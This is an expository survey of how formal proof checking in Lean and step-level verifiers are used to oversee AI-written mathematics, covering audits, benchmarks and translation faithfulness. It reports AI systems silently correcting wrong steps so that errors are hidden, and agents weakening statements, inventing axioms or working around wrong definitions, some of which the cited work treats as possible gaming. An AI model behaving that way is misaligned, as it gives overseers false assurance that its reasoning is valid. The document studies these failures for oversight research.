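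People still have reason to read the informal proofs, but they can misread them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examine 18 reviews of the ten August results. They organized the review project and wrote some of the reviews themselves, so their account isn't independent. One early review reported a reversed condition in a proof about playing n copies of a game at once. The review had the condition as

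(1/(n − |D|)) Σ P(Wᵢ | W_D) > δ.

D is a set of copies, W_D means that the players win all of them, and Wᵢ means that they win copy i. The sum is over the copies outside D, so the formula means that the average chance of winning one of those copies is greater than δ, but the argument requires the chance of losing.

The original manuscript had a bar over Wᵢ, which means "not Wᵢ", so it did refer to losing. Software had dropped the bar when extracting the text from the PDF. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which may have a counterexample, but that formula was never in the proof. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Song (2026) has since proved a stronger version of the result in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*.

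Lean would not have settled this dispute, because a formal proof may use a different argument that avoids an error in the informal one. OpenAI's model formalized the results only after the informal arguments existed, so someone has to compare the two versions as a separate step.

The reviewers found no confirmed error in any of the ten main results, but they did not check everything equally well. One asked for major changes to a chapter on the volume of convex shapes because several steps were too compressed to verify, while another thought minor changes would do. The theorem has a Lean proof, so they disagree mainly about whether the written explanation is good enough.

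In July, a formal tool found a real mistake in AI-written mathematics. Buzzard had asked Fable and ChatGPT to write an introduction to a class of group schemes, and he read the result without noticing anything wrong. He then gave it to the company Logos to formalize. Its system reported that one claim was false and supplied an explicit counterexample. Buzzard found the counterexample much more convincing than a complaint that the argument was hard to follow, and he corrected the text.

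### What people read and what they left unread

| Formal proof | Lines of Lean | What people read in Lean | Informal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | The statement and about 100 other lines | Many experts had read Wiles's proof |
| Grothendieck's question | 1,076 | The statement, plus a quick scan of the file | Buzzard declined to read it |
| Erdős conjecture, two assumptions | 33,087 | The statement, both assumptions and a small part of the proof | Several experts had read it |
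| Erdős conjecture, complete | 1.2 million | Some of the code | Several experts had read it |

None of these proofs was both very long and the only reason to believe its theorem. Experts already had informal proofs of the Fermat and Erdős results, and people can still read the Grothendieck counterexample. If a new theorem had a million lines of Lean and no informal proof that anyone had read, confidence in it would rest on the trusted base alone. If somebody then found a bug in the kernel, mathematicians could recheck the proof with a repaired version. If a lemma failed, Lean would identify it, but nobody would know whether the theorem could be proved without that lemma.

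Besides whether a theorem is true, mathematicians also want to know which ideas its proof depends on and where else those ideas might work. After OpenAI's August release, other mathematicians used the ideas behind its construction of an unusual kind of infinite group to find new examples. They could do this because the release explained the argument in ordinary mathematics. Chen and colleagues call extracting insight that people can understand from machine-written proofs an open problem. Buzzard's own Fermat project is supposed to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will make one.

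Asking the model how its proof works may not be enough. About five hours after Claude finished the part of the Fermat proof that depends on Mazur's work, a human reviewer's remark led it to reread the statements it had proved. It then worked out that it had followed an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper, not the better-known one from 1978.

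## Experiments that check model reasoning one step at a time

Buzzard accepted the answer to Grothendieck's question without reading the informal argument for it. An overseer needs to check each step of such an argument to find out whether it is right or where it first goes wrong. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that try to do this, mostly for school and competition mathematics.

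### From a line of text to a verdict

Checking one step at a time is standard practice, according to *FaithformBench* (2026), and most systems go about it in much the same way. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, give the example of a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. Asked for the original price, a model might write:

1. After a 60% discount, the buyer pays 40% of the original price.
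2. The buyer pays $14.40.
3. So the original price was $36.

The system first splits the text into steps. Cutting at every period would break "$14.40" in two, so Safe asks a model to do the splitting. The system then works out which earlier lines each step relies on. Step 3 relies on steps 1 and 2, which become the assumptions of a Lean statement:

```lean
theorem test (sale_price original_price : ℝ)
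    (h₀ : sale_price = 14.40)
    (h₁ : sale_price = 0.4 * original_price) :
    original_price = 36
```

Next, a prover looks for a proof, here by substituting 14.40 into the second assumption and solving for the original price. If the model had written $24, no proof would exist, and the system could try to refute the step instead. A counterexample would be a sale price of $14.40 and an original price of $36, which satisfy both assumptions but not the conclusion.

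A system can't refute some invalid steps by proving the opposite conclusion. The step "x² = 4, so x = 2" is wrong because x could be −2, but x ≠ 2 doesn't follow from x² = 4 either, so a system that only tries to prove the opposite will find the step inconclusive. To refute it, the system has to look for a number that satisfies the assumption but not the conclusion.

Finally, the system combines the outcomes. Suppose the model had made its mistake in step 1, writing that the buyer pays 60% of the original price. Then the conclusion in step 3, "so the original price was $24", follows correctly, and a system that assumes step 1 will pass it. The system must reject the solution because of step 1. If the translator had taken the discount from the problem instead, the system would have wrongly located the error in step 3.

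When Lean rejects a proof, the system in *Magenta* (2026) uses a model to judge whether the mathematics is wrong or the Lean code is badly written. It sends bad code back for repair and bad mathematics back to the model that did the reasoning. If the judging model is wrong, the system may spend time trying to repair a proof of a false statement.

### Safe and its four outcomes

In Safe, GPT-4o translates the steps into Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, tries up to 16 times to prove each translation. Every step ends in one of four ways: it needs no check, its translation fails, Lean accepts a proof, or the prover fails to find one. Because Safe doesn't try to disprove steps, the last outcome includes wrong steps, mistranslated steps, and correct steps that were too hard for the prover.

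The researchers ran this procedure on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 competition problems. Of the 43,652 steps, GPT-4o produced a valid Lean statement for 30,809 (71%), and the prover proved 25,017 (57%). Another 13% had a statement but no proof. The remaining 29% either needed no check or could not be translated, so between 13% and 43% of all steps were inconclusive.

A proved step is also only weak evidence that the whole solution is correct. About 57% of the proved steps came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40% of the steps the prover failed to prove.

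Safe therefore doesn't reject a solution for one failed step. A small neural network, trained on about 2,000 solutions, sees only the sequence of outcomes and turns it into a score. Safe then combines this score with that of a neural step judge, a model that scores the steps as written. To test it, Liu and colleagues had four models write five solutions to each problem, and Safe picked one. These are the results for two of the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

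| How the answer is chosen | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Only one solution | 49.1% | 76.9% |
| Most common answer of five | 50.5% | 78.9% |
| Lean outcomes alone | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| Best neural step judge | 58.1% | 79.8% |
| Best pair of neural judges | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Safe | 60.0% | 80.4% |
| Perfect choice among the five | 70.8% | 87.8% |

Across four models and three datasets, the Lean outcomes alone did worse than the neural judge Math-Shepherd in 11 of 12 comparisons. Adding them to a neural judge helped, but so did adding a second neural judge. On MATH-500, Safe beat the best neural pair by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, so the formal checks seem to add a little information that a second neural judge doesn't.

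### Algebra software in place of a kernel

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses a looser formal language that allows gaps between lines. Its system, MATH-VF, draws a graph of which statements depend on which. Almost every conclusion depended directly on at most four earlier statements, so the checker needs only those statements as input. The checker is a language model, DeepSeek-V3. It can call the algebra program SymPy and the SMT solver Z3, but its own output determines the final verdict.

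An example in the paper's appendix illustrates the danger. The problem defines

f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1,

and the step to check says that if f(x) < 0, then x² < y. In the printed example, SymPy factors f(x) as (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), Z3 confirms that x² − y + 1 < 0 implies x² < y, and the checker declares the step true. But the last sign is wrong, since the second factor should be x² − y − 1. When x and y are both 0, f(x) is −2 and x² is not less than y, so the step is false. The model may have misreported SymPy's output, or the error may have crept in when the authors wrote up the example. A kernel would have refused any proof of this step.

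The main comparison on MATH-500 is hard to interpret. MATH-VF scores 92% to 96% at judging whether solutions contain errors, while the same model without tools scores 88% to 91%. Translating whole solutions into Rocq scores only 2% to 7%. Between 10% and 21% of the answers were wrong, so a checker that rejected every solution should score at least that much. The Rocq scores are lower, which suggests that the percentages count only correct solutions. If so, a checker that accepted every solution would score 100%.

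The MATH-VF paper reports that its system correctly translated and verified over 90% of the statements in MATH-500 solutions. The paper gives no share of inconclusive steps because the checker reaches a verdict on every step.

### Checking while the model is still reasoning

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets a reasoning model request a check partway through its work, when it reaches a step it identifies as critical. One model translates the step into Lean, another translates the Lean back into ordinary language, and the reasoning model compares the result with what it wrote. If they match, a prover tries to prove the claim and its negation in parallel. The reasoning model can then continue if the claim is proved, change course if it is refuted, or proceed with caution if neither proof succeeds.

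HERMES stores proved steps in a memory. For each new step, it retrieves the three most similar proved steps and gives them to the translator as possible assumptions. Similarity is only a rough guide to what a step depends on, but using it means the system doesn't have to work out the full graph of dependencies between steps.

The researchers tested three models on four datasets, giving each model one attempt per problem. With HERMES, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 95.8% to 98.4% on MATH-500, from 79.8% to 83.3% on college problems, and from 25.6% to 33.6% on HARDMath2, the hardest set. It also rose from 50% to 70% on the AIME 2025 competition, but that is only six more correct answers out of 30. Safe reached 57% on AIME by choosing among five solutions from the same model, or 60% with the newer translator and prover that HERMES uses. Checks seem to help more when the model can still use the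 results to change its solution.

Some of this gain might come just from making the model stop and reconsider. In a test with the slightly older DeepSeek-V3.1, the researchers replaced the prover with Lean's built-in automation to see what the prover contributes. Accuracy on AIME fell from 66.7% to 50%, so the quality of the verdicts seems to matter. Translation matters even more. On HARDMath2, giving the translator four attempts instead of one raised accuracy from 16.6% to 30.3%, while the same change for the prover raised it from 23.7% to 30.3%.

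The prover found proofs for 87% of the translated steps on MATH-500 and 76% on AIME. The rest were refuted or inconclusive. In a sample of the inconclusive steps, geometry was the largest group, probably because Mathlib contains relatively little geometry. People who compared samples of the Lean statements with the original steps judged 86% of the translations faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME.

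### Training on formal feedback

Developers can also use formal checks during training, in the hope that the model will later reason better without them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) starts with a puzzle about test scores. Alice beat Bob, Charlie scored below Alice, and Diana beat Charlie. A model concludes that Diana beat Bob, but a solver can find scores that fit all three facts with either Diana or Bob ahead.

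When the researchers checked existing models' reasoning this way, 39.3% of the steps failed in solutions with the right answer, compared with 52.4% in solutions with the wrong answer. The small difference suggests that many of the failed steps didn't affect the answer, or that some of the failures were translation errors.

They then trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to write short formal checks as they reason and to read the results. Averaged over six benchmarks, the smaller model scored 51.9%, compared with 37.0% for a version trained on the same problems without formal checks. But on AIME 2024 it scored 20.8%, while another model of the same size, which uses Python mainly to calculate, scored 41.0%.

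In an early version, the training examples required an explicit verdict after every step. The model started using Z3 to confirm sums instead of computing them, and its mathematics got worse, so the researchers made the checks optional. The reward in the final training stage depends on the format, the length and the final answer, so a response with an invalid step can still be rewarded if its answer is right. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the steps became more valid.

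*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, March 2026) directly rewards valid reasoning steps. Its 7-billion-parameter model solves logic puzzles whose premises come with formal versions. After its ordinary reasoning, the model lists each step's formal conclusion, the rule it used, and the earlier steps it relied on, which must number fewer than five. A prover then checks the steps. The reward for a right answer is 1 if the prover verifies every step and 0.3 if any step is unverified.

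A model rewarded only for its answers got 91% of the hard puzzles right, but another model judged just 22% of its solutions to be both right and soundly reasoned. With the stepwise reward, those figures were 93% and 76%. On a separate, harder set, the share of solutions judged both right and soundly reasoned rose from 12% to 56%.

It is easy to get these puzzles right for bad reasons, because the researchers removed those whose answer was "uncertain", so a guess between true and false is right half the time. One unsound solution assumed that "not self-centered" means "selfless", which was not in the premises. The soundness scores depend on the judging model, GPT-OSS-120B, but Chen and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found only two that were a little too strict. They also point out that a verified list of steps can leave out part of the reasoning in the text.

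### Neural judges on the same kind of task

Neural step judges don't need a translation. A process reward model scores each step, while a critic model explains in words what is wrong. Researchers often test both on ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or found it free of errors, as *LSR-Ben* (2026) describes, and the judge has to do the same.

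*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that the F1 score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge correctly identifies the faulty step and b is the share of correct solutions it accepts. A judge that accepts every solution has a = 0 and so scores 0, however many of the solutions are correct.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (September 2026) shows why F1 needs to combine results on correct and faulty solutions. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 98% of the correct solutions but found the error in only 46% of the faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 79% of the correct solutions and found the error in 81% of the faulty ones. Their F1 scores, the harmonic means of these percentages, are about 63 and 80. These are not the strongest models of 2026, but the problems are also very easy.

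ProcessBench allows a direct comparison between MATH-VF and a trained neural judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Zhou and Zhang report these F1 scores:

| Source of problems | MATH-VF | Neural judge |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 77.2 | 87.3 |
| MATH | 73.4 | 80.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 69.5 | 71.1 |
| Average | 74.1 | 78.3 |

The neural judge is better on average, but its lead shrinks or disappears on the harder problems. It also needed a large amount of labeled training data, while MATH-VF needed none. The same family of neural judges was still the strongest overall in the September comparison from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

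Finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning is harder than judging whether steps are correct. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 artificial chains of 7 to 10 steps. The best model, Gemini-3.1, classified steps correctly 94% of the time but found the first wrong one only 83% of the time. Another test, PRMBench, requires models to find every wrong step as well as the first, according to *GPRM* (2026).

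*Hard2Verify* (2025) uses harder material, solutions by leading models to recent olympiad problems. It counts any step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, even if the inference is valid. A Lean checker would miss those steps if it tested only whether each step follows from the previous ones. It would also have to trace which steps depend on an error and mark those wrong too.

### Pseudo-formalization

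A pseudo-formalized proof has the structure of a formal proof but is written in ordinary language. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. The rewritten proof has a theorem at the top, propositions below it, and lemmas below those.

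Two kinds of links connect the modules. One kind records which modules use which conclusions, and these links may not form a cycle. The other records which assumptions a module inherits. If a proposition begins "let S be a finite set", its lemmas can use S without introducing it again. Each module inherits from at most one parent, so it can't receive two conflicting meanings of S.

The method then runs in four stages:

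1. A model rewrites the proof, with instructions not to repair or strengthen anything. It then compares the modules with the original and revises any that differ.
2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it cites are correct.
3. A calibrator, another call to the same model, reviews the objections and decides which are real errors and where they occur in the original text.
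4. The system repeats the process several times and keeps every error that any run reports.

An early result in one olympiad solution is that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. This error is easy to miss in a long proof, but in the rewritten lemma the earlier result appears right beside the argument that misuses it.

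Models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, so the method aims to keep the input to each check short. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if each module has at most L characters and lies at most D levels deep, the input to one check has length at most a constant times L(L + D + 1). This limit doesn't depend on the number of modules. But it applies only if the model can divide the proof into short modules, and it doesn't guarantee that any check is right. The model still has to decide what each sentence means, whether each argument is valid, whether a cited theorem applies, and which objections matter.

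The researchers compared pseudo-formalization with asking the same model to judge the whole proof at once. On the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps with either method after eight runs, but pseudo-formalization raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. The researchers also tested both methods on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of those errors. Both also flagged several other places per paper, some of which may be real errors that the authors never mentioned.

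The third test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of these errors and the direct method found 54%, a difference of only about three errors. About three-quarters of each method's objections were right.

Some parts of the method contributed more than others to its results on Hard2Verify. Rewriting the proof helped even when the model then judged the whole proof at once. Removing the comparison with the original made only a small difference. Without the calibrator's judgment, the method did worse than the direct method, so its accuracy depends heavily on a model's judgment of which objections are serious. The model missed more errors when it checked the original steps separately without rewriting them, and it did even worse when it saw each step without the rest of the solution.

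### Right answers and wrong steps

Safe, HERMES and the January training study mostly report gains in final-answer accuracy. A system can improve accuracy by picking better solutions or prompting useful revisions, yet still miss many wrong steps. The March study found a 69-point gap between right answers and sound solutions on the same puzzles, so answer accuracy can be a very poor guide to whether the reasoning is valid.

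An average translation accuracy can hide the same problem, because most steps are correct and an overseer cares most about the wrong ones. *LeanSide* (2026) gives separate figures for correct and incorrect steps in a system that checks students' proofs in Lean. Experts found that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so that the sizes no longer matched. A faithful translation would not compile, so the system's repair loop corrected the student's mistake.

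### Thousands of steps

None of these experiments tests a chain of thought with thousands of steps. Hard2Verify solutions average about nine steps. HERMES limits the problem and reasoning together to 8,192 tokens, while each of OpenAI's October results took an estimated 1 to 20 million tokens, at least 120 times that limit. The research papers are probably the longest texts in these studies, but they are finished proofs rather than chains of thought.

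False alarms become a serious problem in longer arguments. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of valid steps, and these errors are independent, it will pass a valid nine-step solution 91% of the time. It will pass a valid 1,000-step argument only about 0.004% of the time, and will raise ten false alarms on average. If it were also inconclusive on 13% of steps, the low end for Safe, it would leave 130 of the 1,000 steps unsettled.

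Long reasoning also contains more plans and abandoned attempts. Safe can mark a line such as "I'll try induction", which is neither true nor false, as needing no check. But if a model tries a false claim and then drops it, Safe's prover fails on the claim, and that failure is fed to the scoring network whether or not the answer depends on the claim. In HERMES, the model chooses what to check and can backtrack after a refutation. Zhou and Zhang concede that MATH-VF judges whether a step is correct but not whether it brings the solution closer to its goal. Pseudo-formalization requires a finished proof, so someone would first have to extract one from the chain of thought.

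A system could trace dependencies backward from the conclusion and ignore everything else, but it may then skip a step that looks abandoned and is still needed. One solution in Safe's instructions finds the smallest number that meets two conditions. The model writes the number as 3k + 2 and tries k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, none of which works, before k = 4 gives 14. The first four attempts look like false starts, but they are needed to show that 14 is the smallest. A model may also abandon an approach but keep using a bound it derived there. If the system misses that link, it will never check the bound.

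## How often translation into formal language changes the meaning

A step-level checker can only be as good as its translator. The kernel can't compare a formal statement with the sentence it came from, because that sentence is in ordinary language and has no exact form. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Library* that no program can therefore certify a translation. A program can compare two formal statements, but a person still has to confirm that one of them is what the author meant.

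### Three kinds of unfaithful translation

*FaithformBench*, a test of translators from August 2026, distinguishes three ways in which a formal statement can misrepresent a step of reasoning.

In error induction, translation turns a correct step into a false statement. Let a, b and c be the roots of x³ + 3x − 1. Their sum is 0 and their product is 1, so a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. The translator Herald kept the condition abc = 1 but omitted the condition that the numbers are roots. The resulting statement is false because 1, −1 and −1 have product 1 but their cubes add up to −1. A checker would count this translation mistake as an error in the original step.

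A translator can silently correct a wrong step, which makes the formal statement true when the original was false. Given the false claim 2 × 54 = 118, the translator StepFun wrote 2 × 54 = 108. The prover easily confirms the corrected statement, so the overseer doesn't find out that the model multiplied incorrectly.

In the remaining cases, called semantic drift, the translation changes the claim's meaning but not whether it is true. If "there are infinitely many primes" is translated as "there is a prime greater than 10", a proof of the second is no evidence for the first.

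### 12,784 steps and their wrong twins

A prover can expose the first two failures without a human translation for comparison. The translator has introduced an error if the prover refutes its translation of a correct step, and has silently corrected an error if the prover proves its translation of a wrong step.

To test this, the researchers took the 1,179 solutions in ProcessBench that human experts had marked as error-free. GPT-5.2 split them into 15,082 steps and recorded which earlier steps each one relied on. The researchers set aside 2,298 steps that only introduce notation, such as "Let x = 5". For each of the other 12,784, GPT-5.2 wrote a version with a small, plausible mistake, such as a wrong sign or a dropped coefficient. Three models classified an average of 97.8% of the altered steps as wrong. People checked a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9%.

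Eight systems then translated every step into Lean. Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun are small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) trained for this task. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus are general models. The prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had two attempts at proving each statement and its negation.

The overall score is the share of all steps on which the translator demonstrably failed, so lower is better. Suppose the translator produces no valid Lean for 6% of all steps, and the prover refutes the translations of 4% of the correct steps and proves the translations of 30% of the wrong ones. Half the steps are correct and half are wrong, so the score is 6 + 2 + 15 = 23%.

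### The best specialized translator hid the most errors

All four specialized systems often corrected errors silently. Their rates were all high on the grade-school problems, and Goedel had the highest rate on the three harder sets (MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

Goedel was also the best of the four at translating correct steps. It introduced the fewest errors, and it was the only one that produced valid Lean more than 90% of the time on the harder sets. It also had the best overall score, followed by StepFun, then Kimina and Herald with noticeably lower scores. An overseer who chose a system by its results on correct reasoning, or even by its overall score, would therefore have picked the one that hid the most errors.

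The general models all made silent corrections less often than the specialized ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored better overall than Goedel on every set. The prover confirmed the most correct steps when Claude translated them, and refuted the most wrong steps when Gemini translated them.

The researchers think training is the likely cause. Developers train specialized translators to write Lean that can be proved, so a model may learn that a good translation is a provable one. Herald's frequent failures also explain part of the pattern. They lower its rate of silent correction, because a translator that produces no valid Lean for a step can't silently correct that step.

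The general models show that a translator can handle correct steps well without repairing as many wrong ones as the specialized systems do. But the general models are much larger, and their prompt included an instruction not to correct the mathematics and two examples of false steps translated faithfully. The paper mentions no such instruction for the specialized systems. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from training and how much from size or the prompt.

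The researchers also tested the specialized systems on cruder mistakes, made by fixed rules such as changing the last number in a step. The table shows how much the rate of silent correction rose or fell, in percentage points, compared with GPT-5.2's subtler mistakes:

| Translator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel | +2.0 | +10.8 | +10.8 | +8.8 |
| StepFun | +2.0 | +5.0 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
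| Kimina | +1.7 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Herald | −1.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

The researchers attribute the increase to strong translators more readily repairing mistakes that are easy to spot. Some of the increase may also arise because a fixed rule occasionally leaves a step true, as when it changes "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", and a faithful translation of that step is provable.

### How a false step becomes provable

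StepFun really did correct the sum it was given. In the paper's other examples of silent correction, the translator corrects nothing, and the statement becomes provable in some other way:

| Wrong step | Translator | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 | It wrote 12 = 12 and left out the segment |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus | It made n a natural number, so Lean rounds both fractions down to 0 |
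| 1000 − 2 = 686 | Kimina | It added assumptions that contradict one another |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | It assumed the equation and then concluded it |
| 2a + 2b + 3c = 32 (it is 30) | Qwen Plus | It claimed only that some a, b and c satisfy the equations |

Another wrong step says that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. Apart from the theorem's name, Kimina's translation was:

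```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ means the natural numbers, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The assumption is therefore never true, so any conclusion follows from it. When the step gave the correct value of 45, Kimina made x a real number, as it should have.

The mistake about change is the hardest to avoid. Lean's library does not define change, so the translator must take the definition from the problem. If it takes the definition from the faulty step instead, the error becomes an assumption and the prover cannot detect it.

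### Why the measured rates are too low

The scores are lower bounds on failures, because the benchmark doesn't count a translation as a failure if the prover can neither prove nor refute it. A stronger prover could only find more failures. The benchmark also misses semantic drift. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every correct step and 0 = 1 for every wrong one would get a perfect score, although its output would be useless.

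The reliability of a long argument depends on the miss rate, and the rate of silent correction is one measure of that. But it comes from tests on short solutions by older models, with planted errors that may not be typical of the errors models make themselves.

Other studies also find that translations often go wrong, although they define errors differently. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, report that 19% of one leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. In a pilot study of 400 translations, four kinds of change accounted for 94% of the cases that people identified:

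- The translator swaps "for every" and "there is", which would turn "everyone has a mother" into "someone is everyone's mother".
- It leaves out an assumption.
- It makes the conclusion more general than the original.
- It changes the type of an object, for example from real to rational numbers.

*ProofGate* audited 635 machine-written proofs of competition problems, and the kernel accepted every one. In one group, however, an automatic comparison of meaning rated 15.2% of the formal statements as not matching the original problem. This comparison makes mistakes, but the figure is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts found in another study.

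### Twenty papers that all compiled

Translating a whole paper is harder, because the assumptions behind a theorem may be many pages away. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents to formalize 20 research papers on mathematical optimization. One agent translated each definition or theorem, a second compared the translation with the source, and a third repaired any mismatch, until the second agent accepted the translation. Other agents then wrote the proofs. All 20 projects compiled with no gaps.

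Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, two experts per paper, and judged 473 statements faithful. Bai and colleagues report this as 95.7% of 494, but 494 is the number of Lean files. Their results for individual papers add up to 497 statements, which leaves 24 unfaithful and lowers the rate to 95.2%.

Four papers had 21 of the 24 errors, and thirteen had none. If errors had been independent, only six or seven papers would have had none. In the worst paper, a quarter of the statements were unfaithful. Because the errors cluster, a reviewer who finds one unfaithful statement should check the rest of the paper much more closely.

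One unfaithful statement that the checking agent approved came from a remark about a point moving along a path. In the original, the point's distance from its limit shrinks to zero if a condition called the Kadec–Klee property holds. The Lean version leaves out the path, and it assumes the property only to conclude the same property. Its proof is the single word `id`, which returns the assumption unchanged. The original remark begins "By a similar argument", so a reader has to look elsewhere in the paper to learn what is being claimed.

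The proving stage can also make a statement unfaithful. When repeated attempts to prove it fail, the agents may add an apparently missing assumption. The experts accepted such changes if the rest of the paper supported the assumption. But in one case, the agents assumed key facts they were supposed to prove. The final statement was provable, but it claimed less than the paper did.

### Wrong definitions that kept compiling

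A wrong definition does more damage than a wrong theorem because later work depends on it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mistake in its formalization of a logic textbook. Under one of the book's rules, something proved about y can be concluded to hold for everything, but only if no assumption mentions y. Without that condition, someone who assumes that y is even could conclude that every number is even.

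The condition comes at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the rule because the Lean code only describes the book's logic, and a description of an unsound logic is still a valid definition. When an agent tried to prove a later theorem, it kept failing on the cases that involved this rule. It couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, so a human expert had to step in.

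In other parts of the project, agents worked around a wrong statement instead of correcting it, and people later had to undo everything built on it. The human experts rewrote about 30% of the main definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

Meta's project to formalize a combinatorics textbook had similar trouble with the Bender–Knuth involution, a map that changes entries in tables of numbers. The textbook takes five pages to define the map and prove that it works. Roughly, the map swaps how many times two consecutive numbers appear in each row while keeping the row in order. In a simplified case, the row 1, 2, 2 becomes 1, 1, 2.

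Gloeckle and colleagues report that agents working on different parts of the book wrote two conflicting definitions, both wrong. One ignored the rules about which entries may change. The other changed the rightmost surplus entries instead of the leftmost, which in the simplified case would give 1, 2, 1 and put the row out of order.

Agents kept proving lemmas that happened to be true for the wrong definitions. When a lemma was false, they left comments, opened issues and gave counterexamples, but none of them traced the problem to the wrong definitions. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the instructions made this worse, because they emphasized progress on proofs and reviewers resisted changes that would break existing code.

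Misstatements also occur in work on famous problems, as Buzzard found when he checked the assumptions of the first formal disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may replace a problem with an easier one without proving the two are equivalent. Jones prefers models that display their chain of thought, because this shows how they interpreted the question.

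### Translating back into ordinary language

The most common safeguard is back-translation, which Prove2Me and HERMES use to compare Lean statements with the original text. In Theo, the system from *Beyond the Library*, two models do this, and each also compares the Lean code directly with the original. Theo first removes comments from the code, because they may describe what the translator meant to write rather than what it wrote. Another agent reviews every reported difference, and Theo rejects the translation if even one error is confirmed.

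Back-translation is good at exposing a missing assumption or a forgotten case. It is less reliable when Lean's notation looks like ordinary mathematics but means something else. A careless back-translation of Qwen Plus's statement about fractions would copy the wrong equation unchanged, so comparing it with the original would not reveal the error. To see the problem, a reader would have to notice that n was a natural number and know how Lean divides natural numbers. Some unfaithful translations in HERMES also passed this check.

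### Comparing two formal statements

If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can test whether a new translation is equivalent to it. The test has to be stricter than checking that each statement implies the other, because any two theorems do. Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent in this sense to 1 + 1 = 2. Feng and colleagues therefore accept a translation of a theorem only if the two statements are equal by definition in Lean or a particular automatic procedure can prove them equivalent. This test rejects some good translations. The best of 17 models passed it on 20.3% of the items in the logic textbook, and most of the strongest models' failed translations compiled.

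The trusted reference statement may also be wrong. *Ground False* examined the reference statements in six collections that researchers use to test translators and provers, and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% were unfaithful, depending on the collection. A new theorem usually has no reference statement. An overseer could compare two independent translations, but they may agree because both translators made the same mistake.

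### Testing definitions

Programmers test a function by running it on cases where they know the answer, and a similar method works for definitions. For each new definition, Theo lists well-known properties it should have and tries to prove them. If Theo can't, the definition may be wrong or written in a way that makes proofs needlessly difficult. Feng and colleagues also had agents test definitions by looking for strange objects that satisfy them.

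In the Bender–Knuth episode, a simple test that the rearranged row was still in order would have exposed the definition that could produce 1, 2, 1. But many other lemmas were true for the wrong definitions, so those definitions would have passed a badly chosen set of tests. A failed test also helps only if someone acts on it, and the agents in that project had counterexamples.

### Reviewers, human and otherwise

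Model reviewers are cheap enough to run on every statement, and they catch many mistakes but miss others, as the Kadec–Klee remark shows. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* found that how easily a mistake can be detected depends on when the model makes it. Models first translated a logic problem, then proved the result in a separate stage. GPT-5 sometimes invented an axiom during the proof, which can be detected by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises at the start, so the two stages agreed and the researchers' automatic checks found nothing.

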